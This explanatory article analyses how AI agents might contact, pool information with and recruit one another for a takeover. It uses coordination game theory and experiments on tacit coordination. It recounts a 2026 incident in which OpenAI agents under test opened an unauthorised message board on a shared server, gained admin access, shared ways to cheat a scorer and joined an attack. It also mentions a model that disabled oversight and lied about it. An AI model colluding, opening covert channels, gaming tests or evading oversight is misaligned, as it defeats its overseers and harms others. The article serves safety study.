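# How AI systems could share information about a takeover and recruit one another into it

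## What it would mean for AI systems to plan a takeover together

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over people or institutions and the people affected cannot reverse it. It is an extreme case of what researchers call loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with recovery either extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, experts disagree widely about how likely this is, with some considering it implausible and others finding outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible.

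In the classic takeover story, a single system is far more capable than everyone else. Many other scenarios involve a large number of systems that could not take over alone. They would have to make contact, compare what they know about their chances, recruit others and then act. Nobody has reported AI systems attempting this. But AI systems have taken similar steps toward much smaller goals, mostly to cheat on tests, so researchers can now check parts of these scenarios against real cases.

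### Agents, instances and misaligned aims

The systems in these scenarios are agents, which are AI models that run with tools, such as a terminal or web access, and take many steps towards a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the boundary between agents and other AI systems is fuzzy, and reserves the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems.

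An instance is one running copy of a model. Training produces a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run as many copies as their computers allow. Two instances of the same model can work for different customers at the same time, and neither necessarily has any memory of what the other is doing. Copying also makes the business profitable because, as Hammond and colleagues note, developers can spread the huge cost of training over millions of instances.

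Whether copies of one model can plan a takeover together depends on whether they count as one AI or many. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power, counts each running copy of the weights as a separate AI, so an attempt by ten thousand copies of one model is a group undertaking. He suspects that this rule gives odd results in some cases, but he uses it because a single copy is coordinated with itself by default, whereas two copies have to find a way to coordinate, and a developer who monitors their communications can interfere. Identical weights also don't guarantee a shared goal, since each copy might want power for itself in particular. Carlsmith compares this to cloning a psychopathic egoist.

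A misaligned system pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend and would reject. This does not require malice, or even much intelligence. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Carlsmith argues that an AI has a reason to seek power only if it cares about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to acquire the power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from hacking into more computers, but it has no time to do so. There is plenty of evidence that agents are misaligned, but that evidence does not establish that they have aims a takeover would serve.

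### Wanted and unwanted cooperation

Developers often want their agents to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system for reviewing research literature, in which a lead agent splits up the user's question and gives the parts to subagents that work in parallel. Such teams are useful when parts of a task must happen separately and at the same time, when a task is too complex for one agent, or when the owner wants the other agents to continue if one fails.

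Collusion is cooperation between AI systems that the people responsible for them did not want. It may look identical to ordinary teamwork, as when one agent leaves a file and another reads it. This definition is broader than the usual one in economics and law, where collusion means secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense, usually in breach of a rule. Hammond and colleagues use the broader definition because it can be hard to attribute intent to a simple trading program, and because existing law may not cover what AI systems do together.

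Collusion can happen without anyone planning it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents discovering a forbidden strategy while they run, without instruction from any person or organisation they work for. This probably happened with much simpler software at German petrol stations. After stations began adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had adapted towards keeping prices high.

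Hammond and colleagues classify collusion as one of three ways that groups of agents fail. The other two, miscoordination and conflict, are failures to cooperate when people want cooperation. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. The researchers demonstrated this with two language models, one trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. In conflict, the agents have different goals and end up with a worse result than they could have had. When experimenters had language models manage a shared fishery, a pasture and a pollution limit, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

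Under this taxonomy, a joint takeover attempt is collusion from people's point of view, but for the agents it is an ordinary cooperation problem. They might fail because they settle on incompatible plans, or because they want incompatible things once they have won. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, whereas conflict and collusion could get worse. If they are right, developers who train agents to work well together are also removing one of the obstacles to a joint takeover.

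### Why many scenarios involve several systems

A single instance can usually reach only what its job requires. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system's access (the resources and channels through which it can affect the world) from its permissions (the actions it has authority to take, such as running code, making payments or opening accounts). An agent with access to cloud infrastructure may be able to create new computing resources, which a customer-service chatbot cannot do. Thousands of instances together can have a combination of access and permissions that no sensible person would have granted to any one of them. Carlsmith also points out that if one AI has the job of watching another for suspicious behaviour, the two together can do what neither could do alone, because the watcher can approve what it was supposed to stop.

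AI systems may get their most consequential permissions inside AI companies themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that there is a significant chance these companies will hand parts of their research to misaligned agents with permissions like an employee's. Such agents could sabotage the tests of the next model, so that the developer unknowingly deploys a misaligned successor that could join the takeover.

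*Safety Cases* (2024) lists strategies that need many AI systems to take part. Systems could all misbehave at once, which would give developers no chance to tighten their controls between attempts. AI systems that hospitals or electric grids depend on could in effect go on strike. A large group of systems might also share insights to complete research that none of them could do alone.

In June 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an influential early version of the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AIs of roughly human ability would be enough to defeat humanity if there were sufficient copies, whereas earlier writers had mostly imagined an AI vastly more intelligent than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first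 human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. These figures rest on a cost projection that assumed such a system would arrive around 2036, and are best read as a rough indication of scale.

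In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs mostly behave themselves while their numbers and responsibilities grow, and wait for a chance to team up. He compared this to civil wars and revolutions, in which a discontented population avoids isolated, doomed attacks and waits for an opportunity to rise together. He used the same scenario to answer the objection that rival companies and governments would all have AI, so none could dominate. That objection assumes that each AI stays on its owner's side. If the AIs would rather coordinate with one another, he replied, what matters is how strong all the AIs are compared with all the humans.

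However, the essay assumes coordination. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and left the question of why they would for later. He said little about how the copies would recognise their opportunity or know that the others had recognised it. Some later writers regard this part as fairly easy. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), collusion would be rational for any two AIs that could reach their goals more readily by collaborating at humans' expense, and no one would need to program it. Carlsmith was more doubtful in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He thought some analysts were too quick to assume both that AIs with different goals could strike dependable bargains and that uniting against humans would be the obvious strategy, given how much of the power humans start with. The two positions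 are compatible, because AIs might well benefit from joining forces if they could arrange it. The remaining question is what arranging it would take.

### The steps from contact to joint action

It would take roughly four steps: the agents make contact, pool what they know, recruit others and act together.

Contact requires a channel, meaning any place where one agent can leave information that another agent reads. The developer may have built the channel for legitimate teamwork, or the agents may improvise one. Agents can coordinate to some extent without a channel by anticipating one another's behaviour, and copies of one model should be unusually good at this. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) reports that agents collude more easily when they are alike, interact repeatedly and have compatible objectives. But agents can learn very little from each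 other by anticipation alone. Two copies might make the same choice, but one could not find out this way that the other has access to the payroll system.

Agents pool that sort of detail when they combine what each has learned or tested into a shared picture. Pooling requires a channel that can carry detailed information and some reason to believe what arrives over it. For a takeover, the picture that matters is an estimate of whether the attempt would work. Carlsmith treats the likelihood of success as one of the main factors in whether going rogue is rational for an AI, along with how much the AI dislikes the prospect of trying and failing. An instance with access to only part of a company's computer systems would struggle to estimate that likelihood, because it may not know what monitoring exists elsewhere or what other instances have already tried.

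Recruitment means one agent getting another to take part in an action that the second was not assigned. Pooling information gives the recruiter a plan to offer and a reason to think it could succeed. Whether the recruit joins also depends on its own aims. Carlsmith gives two reasons AIs might join forces. They may already want the same long-term outcome, or they may want different outcomes and make a deal from which each expects to gain. An agent with neither reason could refuse, and could also alert a human.

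Joint action then depends on recruiting enough participants with the right permissions and on their acting at the right time. The success threshold is the share of possible participants that must join for the action to succeed. An attempt that falls short of it may do nothing but reveal who took part.

In practice the steps would overlap. A new recruit brings knowledge that changes the estimate of success, and perhaps access to another channel. Still, the later steps depend mainly on the earlier ones, since agents that cannot reach one another cannot pool what they know. Developers also have reason to care about the early steps even when they have led to no harm, because agents that pool a great deal of information but fail to recruit anyone may leave their discoveries where later agents can find them.

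### What kind of evidence exists

The evidence consists of argument, laboratory experiments, and incidents in which agents had lesser aims than takeover. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called the empirical evidence on collusion between modern AI agents limited. In the Hugging Face incident that July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, by the count in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents' main aim was to work out how to fool a test's scorer. Incidents like this are the best evidence that agents can go through the steps involved outside an experiment designed to elicit them. In none of these incidents did agents do so in order to take over, and how much the incidents reveal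 about that possibility is disputed, though Cotra calls this one "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Experiments let researchers choose the aim and vary the conditions, but they are somewhat less realistic. In one that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model instructed to achieve its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. It is hard to know what the model would have done under a less emphatic instruction. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of this general kind and judged that together they make loss of control "weakly plausible". This phrase is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over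 to real use, and all of them tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, which are now well out of date. The review also covers eight properties of individual systems, including deception, persuasion and self-preservation, but cooperation between systems is not among them.

For the largest aims, then, researchers have to rely mostly on argument, and better experiments may only partly change that. Uuk and colleagues suspect that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. To test convincingly whether agents would join a takeover, researchers would have to give them an opportunity the agents believed was real.

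## Why the decision to join depends on what others will do

An AI agent deciding whether to join a takeover is in much the same position as a citizen deciding whether to join an uprising. Joining leaves the agent better off if enough others take part and worse off if too few do, so the decision depends largely on what it expects the others to do. Economists call this a coordination game. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out a simple version that economists have applied to currency crises, bank runs and revolutions. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) fits the same kind of game to data on coups.

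### Two stable outcomes

In this game, many agents choose at the same time whether to join an attempt. An agent that stays out gets 0. An agent that joins gets 1 − c if the attempt succeeds and −c if it fails, where c is between 0 and 1. The attempt succeeds if the share of agents who join is at least t, the success threshold.

Suppose an agent that joins gains 1 − c if the attempt succeeds and loses c if it fails. If the agent puts the probability of success at p, joining is worth p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c on average, so it should join only if p is at least c. With c = 0.7, it stands to gain 0.3 or lose 0.7, so it needs to be at least 70% confident of success. The value of c depends on both how much the agent wants the result and how much it dislikes trying and failing. An AI that expects its developer to delete it anyway has little to lose, so its c would be low.

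Suppose now that t is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. This is stronger than everyone knowing t. If a thousand agents each read the same file in private, they would all know its contents, but none would know that the others did.

When t is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, the game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no agent can gain by changing its decision alone. If all the agents join, the attempt succeeds and each gets 1 − c, while an agent that dropped out would get nothing. If none join, an agent that joined alone would fail and lose c. Outside that range, an agent's best choice doesn't depend on the others, because the attempt succeeds however few join if t is zero or less, and fails even if everyone joins if t is above 1.

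The same agents, with the same aims, payoffs and chance of winning, might all revolt or all stay quiet, depending on what they expect one another to do. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what a group of AI systems would do if those expectations changed.

### When each agent has only a private estimate

Agents planning a takeover would not know t. Each would estimate it from what it had seen of the developer's monitoring and of the other agents, and their estimates would differ somewhat. Even tiny differences change the analysis a great deal.

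Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, introduced global games, in which players observe the true payoffs with small errors. They proved that in games with two players and two options, as the errors shrink towards zero, the players are forced to choose the "risk dominant" option. In a symmetric game, this is the option a player would choose if it thought the other player equally likely to choose either one. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, extended the reasoning to large groups. In the game above, this reasoning implies that agents join only when t is below 1 − c. The rule is easiest to derive if the agents start with a diffuse prior, meaning that they consider every value of t equally likely before they look at their own evidence. With other priors, the rule still holds approximately if the agents' private estimates are accurate enough that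 the prior hardly matters.

The rule comes from the case of an agent whose estimate is exactly on the borderline between joining and staying out. Only agents with lower estimates, who are more optimistic, will join, so the number who join depends on where the borderline agent ranks among the others. The agent can't tell where it ranks, because it doesn't know whether its own estimate is too high or too low. Every rank is equally likely, so from its point of view the share who will join is equally likely to be any number from 0% to 100%.

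The probability that such a share reaches the threshold t is 1 − t, so it is 70% if t is 0.3 and 50% if t is 0.5. The agent is on the borderline when this probability equals c, which happens when t = 1 − c.

With c = 0.7, agents join only if 30% participation is enough. Suppose the attempt needs half of them. Each agent would gain 0.3 if they all joined, and each may be almost certain that half is the right figure. But the borderline agent expects even odds of success, which makes joining worth 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so they all stay out. If c were 0.1, the same agents would join an attempt that needed up to 90% of them.

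The agents cannot simply expect one another to join, as they could when t was common knowledge, because each must allow for others whose estimates of t are extreme. An agent whose estimate is well above 100% stays out whatever the others do. An agent whose estimate is 99% would need nearly everyone to join, but it realises that many of the others probably have estimates above 100% and will stay out, so it stays out too. This gives agents with slightly lower estimates a reason to stay out, and so on downwards. Meanwhile, agents who think the attempt would succeed unaided join regardless, which makes joining worthwhile for agents with slightly higher estimates, and so on upwards. The two chains of reasoning meet at the cutoff, so only one strategy is left.

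More accurate estimates do not remove the problem. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than one percentage point, and an agent estimates t at 50%. It knows that t is at most 51%, so no other agent's estimate can be above 52%. But an agent with an estimate of 52% would have to allow for others at 54%, who would have to allow for others at 56%. After about 25 of these steps, the chain reaches agents who think the attempt is hopeless, so even though every agent knows that success is possible, this is never common knowledge.

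Suppose the errors are larger, with c = 0.7 and estimates that have a standard deviation of ten percentage points around the truth. With a diffuse prior, the equations in Angeletos and colleagues imply that agents join if their own estimate is below about 25%. This cutoff is lower than the 30% rule because an estimate just under 30% leaves too much chance that the true figure is higher. The attempt still succeeds exactly when t is below 30%. If t is 25%, about 49% of the agents join, which is more than enough. If t is 35%, only about 15% join and the attempt fails.

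Morris and Shin point out that an AI system or human revolutionary doesn't have to reason through 25 layers of beliefs about beliefs. An agent would make the same choice in their basic example if it followed a crude procedure: estimate the state of the world, assume that any level of participation is equally likely, and pick the better option. The result therefore depends less on sophisticated reasoning than on agents not knowing what the others intend to do.

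### What public information changes

Much of this ignorance disappears when the agents have the same information and know that they do. A message board that many agents read, like the one in the Hugging Face incident, could provide such information. Each post would give readers evidence about t and let them infer what the others have probably seen.

Angeletos and colleagues give an exact condition for when public information brings back multiple outcomes. They define precision as one divided by the variance of the error. A single outcome is guaranteed only if the precision of the private estimates is at least the square of the precision of the public information, divided by 2π. When private estimates have a standard deviation of ten points, multiple outcomes become possible once the public information has a standard deviation below about 20 points. When private estimates have a standard deviation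 of one point, that threshold falls to about six points. Public information can therefore bring back multiple outcomes even when it is less accurate than each agent's own estimate, provided it is accurate enough that the agents' expectations of one another begin to depend on it.

Once the condition fails, the agents will not necessarily join, because the game can again have both cautious and bold outcomes and the mathematics does not determine which one they reach. A public message that success is unlikely could hold back agents who would otherwise have joined. Morris and Shin show that even when there is only one outcome, a public signal changes behaviour more than its content justifies, because each player also considers how the others will react. They suggest this as a reason why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious.

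A failed attempt also gives the agents public information, if they hear of it. In the repeated version of the game that Angeletos and colleagues analyse, everyone learns from a failed first attack that the regime is not very weak. No agent can then be confident that joining is worthwhile regardless of what the others do, so a stable outcome in which nobody attacks again always exists. Whether further attacks are also possible depends on what the agents first expected. No further attack is possible if they had expected a weak regime, but if they had expected a strong one, new private evidence can eventually make another attack possible, though never inevitable. Periods in which no attack can happen then alternate with periods in which one might. Angeletos and colleagues add that a central bank could stop an attack on its currency by raising the cost of speculating, but that it might have to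 keep raising it as speculators learned more, and might only postpone the crisis.

Agents might be able to solve this problem by telling one another their estimates. Morris and Shin consider two players who can talk before they choose, and find that whether this works depends on how a player that stays out is affected when the other goes ahead. If it gains nothing or is worse off, both can report honestly and go ahead whenever it is worthwhile. If it benefits, it wants the other to go ahead even when it won't do so itself, so the players won't be fully honest. The second case seems more realistic for a takeover. An AI that wanted the takeover to happen would want others to take the risk, so it would have a reason to exaggerate the odds of success, and the others would have a reason to doubt it.

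### Agreement without messages

Agents that cannot communicate might still make the same choice by looking for a focal point, an option that each chooses because it expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. If two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin without conferring, most say heads. The prize is the same for tails, but heads seems the more obvious answer, and each person expects the other to think so too. Agents considering a joint action could use a focal point to decide when to act or where to leave information. They could also use one to decide whether to act at all, although the obvious choice may well be to carry on as before.

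Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether two instances of the same language model pick the same item. They used 16 models and 12 topics, such as a city, a colour, a disease or a positive number. In the first condition, they just asked for an answer. In the second, they told the model that it would receive a reward only if another language model, answering at the same time, gave the same answer. In the third, they told it that it would receive the reward only if the other model's answer was different. They asked each model each question 50 times per condition, with no shared memory, which gave 28,800 answers. They also ran the experiment on 301 people in the United States, who could earn a one-dollar bonus. The table gives the probability that two answers matched.

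| Condition | Two people | Two instances of one model |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 14% | 58% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% |

When trying to match, the instances did so more than twice as often as people, but most of this advantage was present without any incentive to match. The instances agreed 58% of the time when just asked for an answer, and the incentive added 14 points, compared with 17 for people. For three of the 16 models, agreement fell with the incentive. Still, the models did use something like Schelling's reasoning. The number 1 made up 5.8% of the numbers they gave with no incentive and 78.8% of those they gave when trying to match. In their written reasoning, they also discussed which answers another player would find obvious.

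Instances agree much more often when they are similar. When Ballestero and colleagues paired different models with no incentive to match, agreement averaged 36%, well below the figure for two instances of one model but above that for people. Agreement also fell when they gave the instances different personas or raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Instances working in a company would usually have different tasks, documents and conversation histories, so they would probably agree less than instances that receive identical prompts.

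*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) reports more mixed results with multiple-choice questions. More than 20 models answered 28 questions from earlier experiments on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 90 times each, with the options in varying orders. When asked to coordinate, a main group of seven open models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. More reasoning did not help and sometimes hurt. One model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then picked the first option on the list, which doesn't help when the other player sees the list in a different order. Prompting the models to choose the most culturally relevant option brought them up to human level or above, so they could evidently find the human focal points but did not look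 for them by default.

*More than Independent*, a 2026 study by Tan, Olhava and colleagues, reports on groups larger than pairs. Copies of one model were forbidden to share quiz answers, but they passed them on through a shared wiki more often as the number of copies grew.

### Conventions in larger groups

Focal points depend on what the players have in common before they start. A group can also develop a convention through repeated contact, even if no option stood out at first. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with groups of 24 instances of one model. At each step, they picked two instances at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each instance could remember its last five encounters, but its prompt did not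 mention that it belonged to a group.

At first the instances mostly failed to match. Then one letter became more common, and soon the entire group was using it. With three of the four models this took about 15 rounds, and larger groups, of up to 200 instances, reached agreement at a similar speed. No instance was trying to establish a convention for the group. Each tended to repeat a name that had just worked and drop one that had just failed. In data from one model on a version with two names, instances reused a name 99.4% of the time after a success and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure.

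Ashery and colleagues then added instances that always used a different name, to see how many it would take to overturn a settled convention. In earlier experiments on people, it took about 25% of the group. With language models, it took between 2% (one instance in a group of 48) and 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had settled on. This range is a reason not to assume that AI groups have a general tipping point.

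*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind, which offered no rewards. Giordano De Marzo and colleagues set up groups of up to 1,000 instances, using ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each instance started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, instances saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds and were not told to agree, but with most models they tended to adopt the more popular option, and whole groups could end up unanimous.

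The researchers use a number β, which they call the majority force, to measure how strongly a model follows the crowd. If m is the majority's lead as a fraction of the group, an instance adopts the majority option with probability ½[tanh(βm) + 1]. In a group split 60 to 40, m = 0.2. With β = 2, an instance chooses the majority option 69% of the time, which is more than 60%, so the majority grows. With β = 0.5, it does so only 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks. The threshold between growth and shrinkage is β = 1. According to *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), an early version of the study, β tends to be smaller in larger groups, so each model has a group size above which its instances stop reaching agreement.

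Öz puts this limit at around 30 instances for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o, and about 1,000 or possibly more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. These limits are uncertain, since *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalyses the effect and puts the limit for GPT-4o at about 900. It also attributes the limit to perception, because the models recognised a majority of 75 to 25 in a group of any size but became worse at noticing a slim majority in large groups. All of these models are now old, and the more capable ones generally reached agreement in larger groups.

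These instances did not exchange messages, but they could all see a complete count of one another's choices, which is more shared information than the members of a secret plot would usually have. The naming game also gave its players many rounds of practice in which failure had only minor consequences. A takeover attempt would offer neither advantage. The experiments are therefore better evidence that agents could come to share habits, such as where to post and what to call things, than that they could all decide to act at the right moment.

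### Where the model may fail for AI systems

The game assumes that each agent maximises a payoff, but language models often don't behave as if they do. De Marzo's instances followed the majority even though they gained nothing from it, so a real agent might join an action because the others around it had joined, even at odds where joining would not maximise its payoff. An agent might also refuse at any odds because its training had made it unwilling to take part. Such refusals make willing agents join in fewer cases too. If half of the agents would never join and the others know it, the borderline agent expects a share anywhere between 0% and 50%, and with c = 0.7 the cutoff falls from 30% of all agents to 15%. An agent that informs a human could hinder the action even more than one that refuses.

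The game also treats the agents as interchangeable, so only the share who join matters. In a company's computer systems, one instance that can approve code or switch off monitoring might matter more than a thousand that answer customers' questions. A low t would then be misleading, because the attempt would depend on a few particular agents.

A less obvious assumption is that only those who join collect the reward. This fits a bank run, where people who withdraw early get their money back, better than it fits a takeover. An AI that only wants the world to be a certain way gets what it wants if the takeover succeeds, whether or not it took part. With thousands of participants, its own contribution would almost never decide the outcome, so it could leave the risk to the others. If all of them reasoned this way, the attempt would collapse even with t well below 1 − c. Human revolutions have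 the same problem, and organisers deal with it partly by rewarding participants and punishing those who stay at home.

Copies of one model might escape this trap because they reason alike. If one copy decides to join, other copies in the same position will probably decide the same. Ballestero and colleagues state the limiting case as a theorem that two users who run the same deterministic algorithm on the same input always get the same output. A copy in that case is in effect choosing between everyone joining and nobody joining, so it should join whenever t is at most 1, however large c is. With c = 0.7 and t = 0.5, agents who each treat the others' choices as unknown stay out, while perfect copies who reason this way join.

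Partial similarity gives an intermediate result. Suppose an agent believes that half of the possible participants will do exactly as it does, and knows nothing about the rest. If it joins, it can count on 50% participation. If the attempt needs 65%, the other half must supply at least 15 of its possible 50 percentage points. The chance of that is 70% if every level of participation among the other half is equally likely. On this rough calculation, the cutoff for c = 0.7 rises from 30% to 65%.

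Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should count its own choice in this way. Evidential decision theorists hold that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, including news about its copies. Causal decision theorists reply that one copy's choice does not cause the others' choices, so it should take those as given. An AI system need not have a consistent view on this, and may not consider the question at all. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they were playing against an identical copy, the models wrote more about who the other player was, but their answers matched about as often as before.

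Similarity undermines the global-games result in another way. The result relies on agents making independent errors, which leave each agent unsure how its estimate ranks among the others'. Copies with the same weights and nearly the same evidence would make many of the same errors. Each could then predict the others' estimates from its own, which brings them closer to common knowledge and to a game with two stable outcomes. Shared errors could also lead them all to underestimate the developer's defences and join an attempt that was bound to fail.

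Having one model account for many of the players is not always an advantage. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) describes a game with ten players in which groups of exactly four matching choices win. A model advising five of the players earns them 9.998 points each on average, while a model advising four earns them 12.25 each, because the fifth player has no group to join. In the takeover game, however, a larger bloc helps, because copies that make up at least a share t and act together can succeed without anyone else.

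Joint action usually also requires participants to do different things, which puts copies of the same model at a disadvantage. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded two instances of the same model for giving different answers, they still gave the same answer 27% of the time, and instances of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found a related weakness in a guessing game where players saw only how the group was doing. Some people kept the same guess for a whole game, so fewer players had to adjust. None of the language models did this, and their groups' performance often declined more than that of human groups as group size increased.

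But the weakness may disappear when agents can tell one another apart. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents that had picked the same goal each had to decide, without discussion, which of them should have it. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and with one of those five, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, they agreed in 99%.

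## How isolated agents find one another and open a channel

Agents that cannot communicate can coordinate only through what they have in common. In the spring and summer of 2026, several groups of agents got past this limit by creating their own channels. The largest case, the Hugging Face incident, is also the best documented. Wijk and colleagues, from the evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Because most transcripts were very long, the investigators had instances of an OpenAI model do much of the reading, which makes some of the counts and anecdotes uncertain. OpenAI also published its own technical report.

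### The test and its impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Agents were told they would fail if they used any other route.

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their maximum hacking ability. The agents still had to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them download it from an internal server running Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. All the sandboxes shared this server, which was not designed to hide one user's activity from another.

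ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of its tasks have no solution because the specified flaw does not allow a break-in. This was unintentional, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. This share may be lower than ExploitGym's estimate because OpenAI counted a task as answered even when agents got the correct flag by a forbidden route.

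Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so being stuck evidently had a lot to do with joining it. This may be partly because an agent with an unsolvable task has more time to look around than one that finishes early. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. The two models are similar in scale, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents, and it had learned that other agents could be useful.

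### Improvised messages from May to July

The first known request from one agent to others dates from 12 May, during training. An agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note on the Artifactory server asking any agent that found the file to upload it. The next day, other agents exploring the server began to find such notes and leave their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login for installing software.

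Training seems to have strengthened agents' habit of communicating without authorisation. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well. When the company later reviewed the reasoning from past training, it found rare cases in which agents had written notes into shared systems, often just to remember something or to test a tool. Other agents that found the notes sometimes inferred that other agents were present and began to use the same place to collaborate. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that the behaviour grew out of legitimate training with a collaboration tool, in which working with other agents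 was rewarded.

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before. On 4 July, they generated so much activity that the server went down, and the security investigation that followed found signs of the break-in. OpenAI switched to a fresh server on 6 July, which erased all the messages. It also removed the shared login from new sandboxes and blocked the flaws that agents had used, then resumed the cyber tests on 7 July.

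However, OpenAI had trained the research model while the old board existed, so wiping the server deleted the messages but not whatever the model had learned about leaving them. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some of them were exchanging messages again through a different feature of the new server.

### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

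The board that most agents ended up using began separately a few hours later, with an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841. Its task was to attack a program called PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer through one particular bug. While searching Artifactory for useful code, it noticed that it could create folders on the server. It made some to test whether they could help it cheat, but was not yet trying to contact anyone.

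Over the next seven hours, PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. The target program throws away the output of the faulty code, so nothing the agent did with the bug could lead it to the flag. It had also noticed that many other agents were installing packages from the same server. It reasoned that "other agents may solve same or related tasks" and that folder names could carry messages to them. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it created a folder with this name:

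`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

In other words, an agent working on the PhaseOne program and bug ARV010841 had found that nothing uses the bug's output, and wanted ideas. OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 that day, about when PHASEONE10841 was making its test folders. The two accounts therefore probably differ on what counts as a message.

Other agents soon looked in the same part of the server, saw the folder name and worked out how to post messages. Three hours after the request for help, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, the totals were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. Many agents expressed excitement at discovering the board, and one wrote, "We've found other agents!" PHASEONE10841 concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, and seems not to have realised that it had started this.

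The board kept growing as OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. These agents found a channel already full of information, so they did not have to invent one. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched had taken part, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Requests for help were very common on the first evening, but over the whole period, messages that shared information or ideas, mostly about ways to cheat, outnumbered questions and requests by about 37,000 to 19,000.

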